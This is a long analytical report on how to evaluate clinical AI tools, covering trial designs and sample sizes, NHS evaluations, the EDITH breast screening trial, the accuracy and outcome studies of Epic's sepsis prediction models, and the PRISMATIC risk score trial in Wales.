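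A trial that randomises individual patients needs the fewest participants, but it works badly when staff carry habits from one patient to the next or when patients compete for places in the same queue. Suppose a triage tool moves the half of patients assigned to it up by two days and pushes the other half back by two. The trial would show a four-day difference between the groups, although the average wait had not changed.

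| Design | Error it removes | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Lasting differences between hospitals | Trends, seasons and other changes |
| Interrupted time series | A trend already under way | Another change in the same month |
| Before-and-after with matched control sites | Trends that all hospitals share | Sites with the tool were going to improve faster anyway |
| Stepped rollout in random order | Choice of who goes first | Effects of time, and updates between steps |
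| Cluster trial | Choice of who gets the tool | Chance differences when there are few sites |
| Individual randomisation | Differences between sites and teams | Effects of one patient's care on another's |

### How many patients?

Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients die, and the buyer hopes that a tool will reduce this to 4%. Researchers usually test at the 5% level and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. The number of patients needed in each group is then:

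(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but outcomes in the same hospital are correlated because patients share its staff and its local population. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between sites. With an average death rate of 5%, even an intra-cluster correlation of 0.01 means that a typical site's true rate is about two percentage points above or below the average, which is twice the effect the buyer is looking for.

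With 500 patients per site, a cluster trial has to multiply its numbers by:

1 + (500 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 6

That makes roughly 40,000 patients in each group, spread over about 80 sites. Collecting more patients at each site barely reduces the number of sites needed. With 5,000 patients per site, the sample-size multiplier is 51, and the trial still needs nearly 70 sites per group. The trial can be smaller if the analysis also uses each site's earlier results, or if it randomises days instead of hospitals.

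No single trust can run a trial of that size. It has to rely on national studies to learn whether a tool affects deaths, but it can use its own evaluation to measure an outcome more directly tied to the tool, such as the time from an alert to the first antibiotic.

### Thirteen evaluations

The NHS AI in Health and Care Award is the largest attempt so far to evaluate AI products inside the NHS as they go into use. Its independent evaluators had 13 products to cover, ranging from stroke imaging to a system that predicts who will miss an appointment. They looked at eight domains: safety, accuracy, effectiveness, value for money, fit with the sites, implementation, whether the product could spread, and whether its use could last. All 13 evaluations planned to ask whether there was an economic case, but only seven planned to ask whether the product affected patients' outcomes, and only two whether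 access or outcomes differed between demographic groups.

Two of the 13 planned a trial randomised by site. The others were before-and-after studies, some with a matched control site. Randomisation was sometimes impossible because hospitals already had the product. At the stroke sites, some of which used a competitor's software, staff resisted switching products and waiting for random allocation.

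The advice to allow at least two years is based on the total length of the stages. Design, research approval and contracts take several months, and measuring the baseline takes several more. Then there is a bedding-in period, while staff learn to use the product and engineers adjust its thresholds. The plan should state how long this period will last, so that no one can later dismiss bad months as bedding-in. The evaluation should count harms from the first day of use, because patients are exposed to the tool from then on.

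Many of the plans could not be carried out as intended in the hospitals. Some sites decided not to install the product. One evaluation lost cases because doctors were using a particular heart test less often. The team evaluating the chest-image software that clinicians ignored replaced its comparison of sites with a study of past cases and a survey. That was a sensible use of the remaining money, but the team could then only study what the tool might change.

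The evaluators still learned things that the companies' own figures did not show. Some measured a different accuracy from the one the company had reported. In *Lessons From the NHS AI Awards*, Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues at King's College London found that many of the tools they evaluated were accurate on their own but caused friction in use, sometimes by creating more work than a department could sustain. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* is more positive about the wider programme that included the award, and reports early evidence of savings and better outcomes for some products.

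The timetable also depended on whether a project was a service evaluation or research. Research needs approval from the Health Research Authority, but a service evaluation does not, because it only examines care that patients are receiving anyway. Some teams classed their project as a service evaluation and then found that hospitals and the managers of national datasets would not release data without proof of approval. NHS England advises getting written confirmation from the Authority that a project is a service evaluation. Randomly allocating patients to different care normally makes a project research.

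### Too slow or too weak?

NHS England wants future programmes to favour quasi-experimental designs, which make comparisons without random assignment, combined with interviews. These designs let a supplier update its software during the study and can still work if a site drops out, while the interviews help explain why a tool works at one hospital and not at another. NHS England says this agrees with advice from the Health Foundation, an independent charity. *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes the charity's current work with stakeholders on rapid evaluation. Speed is a reasonable concern because a trial that takes four years may report on software that is no longer sold. Some questions don't need a comparison group, such as how hospitals buy and install the software, which Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied in a rapid evaluation, *Procurement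 and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*.

One objection to weak studies is that they favour whoever makes the boldest claim, and the evaluations of Brainomix's stroke software illustrate this. An early report on the trade site Medical Device Network compared a thrombectomy rate of 5.7% at hospitals with the software to a national average of 3.6%, but the hospitals in the evaluation already had a higher rate before they got the software. NeuroNews' *Brainomix announces increased thrombectomy rates at UK centres using its AI software* later reported a rise of 115%, one and a half times the rise at 73 other hospitals. The final paper reported a rise of 100%, against 63% at 81 others. Four of its authors, including the corresponding author, work for Brainomix, although the paper states that people independent of the company did the analysis. By the summer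 of 2024, more than a year before that paper appeared, every stroke centre in England had AI software, so a comparison with hospitals that had none was no longer possible.

NHS England could reply, probably correctly, that the final result supports the rollout and that waiting would have meant some patients missed a thrombectomy. The national thrombectomy rate has kept rising, from 3.9% to 4.4% in 2024/25 according to LBC's *AI helps stroke patients to get help faster*, but nobody can now say how much of that rise is due to software.

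A quick study can also end up taking longer if decision-makers later ask for a different design. Patil and Stavropoulou (2026), in *Beyond the pilot phase*, interviewed 18 people at 11 companies that two national schemes had funded to try out AI in the NHS. One company said it had delivered everything it promised and was then told that decision-makers wanted a randomised trial, so it had to design one after the funded project. Another interviewee complained that the evidence requirements kept changing. The companies have an interest in blaming the evaluators, but a buyer could have decided at the start which design would be convincing enough.

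NHS England's evidence for the quicker designs is limited. The review behind its advice ran from October 2022 to March 2023, when only four of the 13 evaluations had interim results, so it could show that such studies were easier to set up but not that their answers were right. Unity Insights, which carried out the review, also evaluated two of the products. The two-year advice comes from a programme in which 11 of the 13 evaluations were not randomised. Getting approvals, agreeing contracts, collecting baseline data and bedding in the tool take time under any design, so leaving out randomisation saves less time than its critics suggest.

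A before-and-after study with good controls is enough when a decision based on a wrong result would be easy to reverse, as with an AI scribe on a one-year contract whose main benefit is time saved, measured in system logs. A tool that can miss cancers or change who gets treated should be tested in a randomized trial before every hospital has it.

### When the product changes, and when the plan does

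A trial can keep its primary outcome fixed even if the product changes. The plan can describe the tool by its function, for example software that alerts radiologists to abnormal X-rays, and the analysis can include every patient, whichever version was running, as long as the trust logs the date of each update. The result then shows the effect of the product with its updates, which is what the trust pays for. A separate analysis by version can check whether the effect changed, though each version may have too few patients for a clear answer. If an update adds a new function, such as diagnosis suggestions in an AI scribe, the plan no longer describes the product and the trust needs a new plan.

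Changes to the plan are legitimate when the people making them cannot know in which direction the changes will shift the result. It also helps if someone outside the project approves them, as the AI Award's advisory group did when evaluators asked to change their plans.

| Change | Reasonable if | Suspect if |
|---|---|---|
| More sites or more months | Patient numbers are below plan and nobody has compared the groups | The result is just short of significance |
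| Removing a site | It cannot supply data | Staff there ignored the tool, or its results look bad |
| A new primary outcome | Nobody has seen any results, and the plan records the date and reason | The original outcome shows no effect |
| A longer bedding-in period | Installation was late, and nobody has seen any results | The first months went badly |
| A switch to past records | The report says that it answers a different question | The report keeps the original claim |

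If a team tests a useless tool at the 5% significance level, tests it again after collecting more data, and stops as soon as either result is significant, the risk of a false success rises to about 8%. With five tests, the risk is about 14%.

### Randomising before everyone has it

The NHS is running a randomised trial of AI in breast screening before rolling it out. The trial, called EDITH, will test whether software can take over part of the work of reading mammograms. Two experts now read every mammogram in England, and fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, according to 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Xinhua news agency report on the trial's launch. The trial's public registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Women take part unless they opt out.

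Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three arms. In the first, two experts read the images as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers the first may have missed. In the third, AI sorts the images beforehand, so that one expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read the rest. At least one person reads every image in all three arms. Each centre uses a single AI product, also chosen at random.

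The trial has two primary outcomes, each with a margin fixed in advance. For cancers found, the smallest difference that matters is one more per 1,000 women. For recalls, when a woman has to come back for more tests, AI passes if it causes no more than two extra per 1,000. With 220,000 women in each arm, these margins equal 220 more cancers found and 440 more women recalled. The recall margin works like a harm limit, but it is used to judge the result at the end, not to stop the trial. Women whose images the software cannot read, for example because of breast implants, get the usual two readers but still count in the arm they were allocated to, so the result describes the service as it would really run.

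The trial is this large because cancer is rare. If two readers find eight cancers per 1,000 women, detecting a rise to nine takes about 132,000 women in each arm, before any allowance for clinic days. The hypothesis in the registry entry is also stricter than usual, since the trial must show a gain of at least one per 1,000, not just a gain above zero. If the hypothesis is taken literally, software that truly found exactly one more cancer per 1,000 would usually fail. The entry listed no statistical analysis plan when it was last edited in November 2025, and such a plan should settle how to read the hypothesis.

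EDITH also supports the complaint about speed. UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced the trial in February 2025, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI products were expected to be in use from that April. The ethics committee approved the trial in November 2025, and the registry listed May 2026 as the date for the first woman to join. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch, with £10 million in funding, on 23 November 2026, 21 months after the announcement. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed in December that recruitment had begun.

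The five products will have changed by the time the results come out, but EDITH mainly tests an arrangement of people and software. The question of whether one reader with AI can replace two will probably outlast any version of the software. Towards the end, the researchers will also run the participating companies' products on mammograms from the trial to see which works best with each make of scanner.

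Finding more cancers does not necessarily mean fewer deaths, since some small tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers will therefore record the size, type and grade of each cancer, and count the cancers that appear between one screening and the next, which a reader may have missed. This count requires following each woman for about three years. The primary analysis comes first, at the end of the four-year trial, so the NHS may have to decide whether to change its screening before it knows how many cancers the software missed.

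## What happened when hospitals bought sepsis prediction tools?

Hundreds of American hospitals switched on Epic Systems' sepsis model, first released in 2018, before outside researchers had published large tests of its accuracy. England, by contrast, is testing AI in breast screening before every clinic uses it. Few studies have checked whether patients do better with the model's alerts. The best evidence on whether sepsis alerts affect deaths comes from a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia, which tested a rule based on three vital signs, without AI.

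### When does sepsis begin?

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review, cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. Treatment starts with antibiotics and fluids, and speed seems to matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% rise in deaths. Patients who wait longer may also differ in other ways, so the true effect of delay could be smaller.

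Early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, and no single test confirms it, so researchers identify cases afterwards by applying one of several rules to the records. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, requires a laboratory culture and antibiotics close together, plus a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospitals, requires signs of inflammation and organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance rule from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, requires a sustained course of antibiotics and organ damage.

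Dutta and colleagues applied all three rules to the same patients. They ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a private non-profit hospital group in Massachusetts. For each rule, the table uses the alarm setting that best balanced missed cases against false alarms.

| Rule | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning before onset |
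|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A supplier could truthfully quote the 0.94, although under that rule 93 of every 100 flags would be false.

A tool's measured accuracy also depends on when sepsis officially starts. In a hypothetical case, a man arrives at hospital at 8:00 with a fever. At 9:00 a doctor suspects sepsis, orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics. The tool, which uses antibiotic treatment as an input, raises an alarm at 9:15. At 10:30 the laboratory reports that his kidneys are failing, and he now meets the definition of sepsis. The alarm counts as 75 minutes' warning if a study includes every alarm before 10:30, but the case counts as a miss if the study includes only alarms before the doctor acted.

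In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians write-ups of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time seven hours before sepsis onset under the Sepsis-3 definition. People reading a case in a sepsis survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than doctors on a busy ward. Even so, a tool that predicts Sepsis-3 onset 3.4 hours ahead may be alerting staff to patients they should already be treating.

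### The first Epic model

Epic's documentation gave the first version of its sepsis model an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three health systems. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan, a state university that owns its hospital, published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They calculated an AUROC of 0.63 from the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays.

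The model flagged 6,971 of those stays, or 18%. Only 843 of the flagged patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Of the 843 patients it caught, doctors gave 660 antibiotics in time anyway, so an alert might have helped only the other 183, or one flagged patient in 38.

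Definitions explain much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician ordered antibiotics or laboratory work. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh does not accuse Epic of miscalculating, and a buyer who had only asked Epic to confirm its figures would have received an honest confirmation.

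Epic replied that Michigan had set the alarm threshold too low, which produces more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. This defence is weak because Michigan used a score of 6, and *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic itself recommended a score between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases than the two-thirds the tool already missed, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also argued that its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths in a sample of 11,500 patients elsewhere. Evidence about deaths would matter more than any AUROC, but its value depends on how the researchers counted them.

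### What the doctors already knew

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, calculated the first version's accuracy three times using its scores from 77,582 hospital stays, each time excluding more of the late scores.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
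| Until staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of patients had sepsis, so a flagged patient in the last row was no more likely to have it than a patient picked at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that the model's data partly reflect the doctors' own suspicions, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

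Part of the drop may also have occurred because less information is available about a patient earlier in the stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that left out everything doctors had ordered. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third calculations, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On these figures, perhaps 60% of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC came from the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the rest from its reliance on doctors' actions.

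The Epic sepsis model's performance varied widely between hospitals, so results from one university hospital may not hold elsewhere. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities examined more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals in one US network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the nine AUROCs, which run from 0.54 to 0.72. The model tended to do worse where sepsis was more common. At the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from their other conditions.

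Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with the two from Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping dates at the same hospital, so the pooled figure very probably counts many stays twice. This hardly changes the figure, since both Michigan results are close to the average. All the data come from the first version.

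Harris Health, the public hospital system of the county around Houston, switched on the first version of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022, more than a year after Michigan's paper. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers the following year's 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments. Of 5,433 patients with sepsis, only 550 developed it within six hours after an alert. Among the patients with sepsis who triggered an alert at any time, half did so after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning was zero minutes. Most of Harris Health's patients are Hispanic or Black and have low incomes, and the researchers think they differ from the patients on whom Epic built the model. The researchers could not assess whether the timing of the alert affected patients' outcomes.

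### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital adjusts using data from its own past patients. In a 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. Three are public or safety-net institutions, and the fourth, Emory, belongs to a private university.

The first version had an AUROC of 0.65–0.84, depending on the system, and the second had 0.82–0.92. At settings that caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. Wong and colleagues repeated Kamran's test by discarding every score that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (which shows whether tissues are short of oxygen). The second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90. In the cases it caught, the second version was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors.

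This answers the main objection to the first version, though the evidence from Massachusetts is less clear. Dutta and colleagues found no real loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic. But when they stopped at the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 while another measure of accuracy rose, so the result is hard to interpret.

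The choice of patients also makes the newer figures look better. In Dutta's study, patients went home from the emergency department after two-thirds of visits, and a model can easily rank most of those patients below someone with failing kidneys. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. In Wong's study, the two systems with the highest AUROCs were the two where the median visit lasted about five hours. A hospital that wants an alert for its wards should ask for results from ward patients only.

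The AUROC also depends on how scores are counted. At Michigan, the second version's AUROC was 0.82 when Wong and colleagues counted each patient once, and 0.75 when they counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. The first figure suits choosing which patients to discuss at a morning meeting, while the second is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to respond to a particular alarm.

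Hospitals also cannot rely on each other's alarm thresholds. The threshold at which the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss many of those cases if it used Emory's threshold.

In 2026 an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, and that Epic already advises customers to test and adapt its tools locally. The point about versions is fair, but Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second. The old results were still relevant to hospitals using the first version. None of the studies of the second version measured whether patients did better.

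### Did patients do better?

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of alerts in emergency care, found that three of its 11 studies measured what happened to care or patients after the alert went live, while the other eight measured only accuracy.

Dutta and colleagues know of one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. It compared a hospital before and after the alert was introduced, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. Dutta's group distrusts the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alert may have led staff to record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 patients with sepsis in a year, and 150 of them die. After the alert is introduced, staff also record 150 milder cases that they would previously have called pneumonia, and three of these patients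 die. The death rate falls from 15% to 13.3% (153 of 1,150), although the hospital has not saved anyone.

The same doubt applies to the result for COMPOSER, a sepsis model that the University of California San Diego developed and uses in its own emergency departments. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began to receive its alerts, and the share of patients who got the full package of recommended care rose by five percentage points. The study compared periods before and after the alerts began, so it could not rule out the effects of other changes. The rise in recommended care makes a real benefit more plausible, because the alerts would have to improve care in order to prevent deaths. But in the example above, new recording habits alone produced a fall of about the same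 size.

TREWS, from Johns Hopkins, a private university, has the largest study. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and Taj and colleagues describe an analysis of the 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician responded to the alert within three hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* calls this rare prospective evidence that an AI alert can change outcomes. That overstates the result, because every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones. Staff may respond slowly when a patient's symptoms are confusing or the department is overwhelmed, and either could raise the risk of death regardless of the software. The English stroke study has the same weakness, because staff chose which patients to review with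 AI.

Two randomised trials avoid this problem, though both are small. The first randomised emergency department patients at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, to usual care or to usual care plus a sepsis flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues report that among the 598 patients with sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 without. Patients in the flag group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days against 22.5. The flag very probably came from the first Epic model, which MetroHealth used until it adopted the second.

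So a model with a poor reputation may have helped patients when a pharmacist was ready to act on it. The trial cannot separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the pharmacist, and another study that Kamran and colleagues cite found that patients did not get antibiotics faster with the same model. The published comparison also covers only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out any antibiotics that staff gave to people the model flagged by mistake.

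The second trial, at a teaching hospital in Thailand, randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. Among patients with sepsis, 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, because most patients were already getting prompt treatment.

If an hour's delay in giving antibiotics raises deaths by 4%, giving them four minutes sooner would prevent about one death in 400, and MetroHealth's 42 minutes about one in 36. Neither trial could have detected effects this small. A trial that randomises individual patients needs about 4,700 people with sepsis in each group to show even a fall in deaths from 15% to 13%, and these trials had around 300. The larger claims call for some caution, because a fall of 1.9 points from 15% would require antibiotics about three hours sooner for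 every patient, unless the alert also improved care in other ways, such as more fluids or closer observation.

### Three vital signs in Saudi wards

The SCREEN trial was large enough to use deaths as an outcome. It took place on 45 wards at five public hospitals belonging to Saudi Arabia's Ministry of National Guard. The hospitals programmed their own record system to raise an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion). They did not buy a prediction model for this.

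The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped rollout. For the first two months, the system calculated alerts on every ward but hid them from staff. Every two months after that, staff on five more wards, in random order, began to see the alerts. The system sent each alert to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the doctors, and required a nurse and a doctor to acknowledge it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the wards' clinicians also received training in how to respond.

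The investigators named one primary outcome, death in hospital within 90 days, and counted it among everyone on the ward. Recording more mild sepsis does not change the number of patients on a ward, so this measure avoids the problem in the billing example. They published *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* before the results, so readers can check the final analysis against it.

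*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports outcomes for about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was about 15% lower on wards where staff could see the alerts. Some harms were also more common on those wards, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary for hospital managers. More patients needed kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. Staff also made more emergency calls for resuscitation, though it is unclear why.

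Earlier antibiotics alone seem unlikely to explain such a large fall in deaths. According to the summary, the alerts may also have led nurses and doctors to talk to each other more. The trial ran through the first waves of Covid-19, when care was changing everywhere, although the random order of the wards and the hidden alerts make this less of a problem than in a before-and-after study. The trial compared the alerts with no screening, but English hospitals already use a national early warning score based on vital signs, so they should probably expect a smaller benefit.

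No trial described here has compared deaths under an AI alert with deaths under a simple rule. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, report AUROCs above 0.9 at all four sites for Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a more consistent result than that of Epic's first model. A buyer would still want to know how many more lives it saves than a trained nurse checking three vital signs.

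### What a hospital could have written down in 2018

Epic's model is part of its record system, so a hospital could start using it without a tender or a specification. The time to specify outcomes was when the hospital decided to switch it on. The table compares targets a hospital might reasonably have set with Michigan's results for the first version. The net benefit calculation uses a threshold probability (p) of 10%, equivalent to assessing ten patients to find one with sepsis.

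| Target fixed in advance | Michigan's result | Problem exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of at least 0.75 over the whole stay | 0.87 | No |
| AUROC of at least 0.75 before staff order a test or treatment | 0.47 | Yes |
| Flags at least 60% of sepsis cases | 33% | Yes |
| No more than ten patients assessed for each case found | Eight | No |
| Net benefit above zero | +0.004 | No |
| Net benefit above zero, counting only cases that staff had not treated in time | −0.015 | Yes |

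The last two rows differ only in what counts as a correct alert. If all 843 cases count, the model is slightly better than no alert. If only the 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time count, it is clearly worse. The usual formula counts all 843, so a hospital that followed it would have kept the tool.

The hospital could easily have learned this by running the model for three months without showing clinicians its alerts. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so the test would have covered some 730, enough to estimate the share the model caught to within about three and a half percentage points.

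Choosing outcomes to measure after go-live would have needed more care. A target for deaths among patients with a sepsis billing code could have made the tool look effective even if it wasn't preventing deaths. Counting deaths among all ward patients would have avoided this problem, but a single hospital has too few patients to detect a plausible change. The time from arrival to the first antibiotic is practical if the hospital has a comparator and measures the time in every patient who meets a fixed definition, as MetroHealth did.

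A target for faster antibiotics also needs a limit on harm, because the easiest way to meet it is to give antibiotics to more people. Michigan's model flagged 6,128 patients who did not have sepsis. If doctors had started antibiotics for one in ten of them, 613 people would have received drugs for a condition they did not have, more than three for each of the 183 patients the alert might have helped.

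## Do risk scores for whole populations reduce emergency admissions?

A population risk score covers everyone registered with a GP practice and estimates each person's chance of an emergency admission, usually over the next twelve months. When Welsh practices adopted such a score in random order, emergency admissions did not fall, and the researchers concluded that they had risen slightly.

About half of England's emergency admissions come from 5% of the population, and perhaps one in five is avoidable. Unplanned admissions also generally cost more than planned ones, according to the Health Economics Unit's *Risk stratification* (2024). A practice that knew who was most at risk could visit them at home or review their medicines before a crisis. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* notes that risk scores tend to be more accurate than clinicians' opinions.

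The Welsh Government commissioned PRISM, a score that combines 37 items from GP records, hospital records and a deprivation index. It sorts each practice's patients into four groups. The PRISM trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, assumes each group needs a different kind of care. The table applies the admission rates the trial recorded without PRISM to a practice with 10,000 patients.

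| Risk group | Patients | Emergency admissions per patient per year | Admissions per year | Care assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 8,000 | 0.06 | 480 | Prevention |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.29 | 435 | Supported self-care |
| 3 | 450 | 1.07 | 480 | Disease management |
| 4 (highest) | 50 | 3.48 | 175 | Individual case management |

The 50 patients in the top group account for only 11% of the practice's 1,570 admissions. If case management prevented one in five of the top group's admissions, the practice's total would fall by about 2%. A 5% fall would require preventing nearly half of their admissions, or 12% of the admissions in the top two groups, which would mean case-managing 500 patients.

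The approach also assumes that people at high risk can be helped. A patient with advanced heart failure may have a very high score and need hospital care whatever the GP does, while one with badly controlled asthma may score lower and be easier to keep out of hospital. Researchers call this capacity to benefit "impactibility". Staff also need time and something to offer. A GP interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* wanted any new tool to come with effective treatments that staff were trained to deliver.

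### The PRISMATIC trial

*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports the PRISMATIC trial. The researchers invited all 77 practices in one South Wales health board, part of the public NHS, and 32 volunteered. They grouped these practices into 11 clusters and used random numbers to decide when each cluster would get PRISM. The data cover 230,099 patients from February 2013 to September 2014.

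Each practice received the software, two hours of training, a handbook, a help desk and advice from two local GPs. The researchers did not specify how practices should use the scores. They measured the primary outcome, emergency admissions, from routine records for every patient, whether or not a GP had looked at that patient's score.

With PRISM, there were about five more emergency admissions a year per 1,000 patients, on a base of 160. NHS costs rose by £76 per patient per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106), although the software and its support cost only 11p per patient in the first year. The trial found no difference in deaths. Patients' physical health scores appeared to improve, but the lowest-risk patients had the worst scores, so the scores are hard to trust.

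The main result is less clear than the published conclusion suggests. A few patients have many admissions, so Snooks and colleagues ran their tests on a logarithmic scale, which reduces those patients' influence. On the ordinary scale, the effect reverses direction in the two highest-risk groups.

| Risk group | Admissions per patient per year without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted difference | Adjusted difference, log scale |
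|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.37 | +0.053 | +0.026 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.05 | −0.035 | +0.061 |
| 4 (highest) | 3.48 | 3.30 | −0.063 | +0.110 |
| All patients | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.005 | +0.011 |

The researchers report that the effect grew with predicted risk, but it did so only on the log scale. Similarly, days in hospital rose by 3% on the log scale but fell slightly on the ordinary scale. The differences on the ordinary scale have no published confidence intervals and may be due to chance. The intervals for the log results are probably too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for lasting differences between practices but apparently not for practices changing at different rates.

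The trial is therefore good evidence that PRISM did not produce a worthwhile fall in admissions, and weaker evidence that it caused a rise. Without an outcome fixed in advance, a supplier could have advertised that patients at the highest risk had 5% fewer admissions and spent 12% fewer days in hospital. A buyer's plan should also specify the scale. The ordinary average is usually better because a health service has to staff and pay for every admission.

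### Why might admissions have risen?

Snooks and colleagues suggest that the scores alerted GPs to needs they had missed, and that GPs then sent patients to hospital more readily, but the trial did not test this. Staff logged in to PRISM only 260 times, about eight times per practice, though most practices printed lists and may have used those. Taken at face value, the trial's cost estimate means that this use led to more than £17 million a year of additional care. A bigger problem for the explanation is that about 60% of the estimated additional cost came from the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom practices had little reason to look up.

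A payment scheme could also have contributed. The NHS in Wales paid practices to identify and actively manage the 0.5% of patients at highest risk, but the trial practices did not have to start until they had PRISM. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the paid work. The scheme is documented, but it doesn't explain the rise among low-risk patients either.

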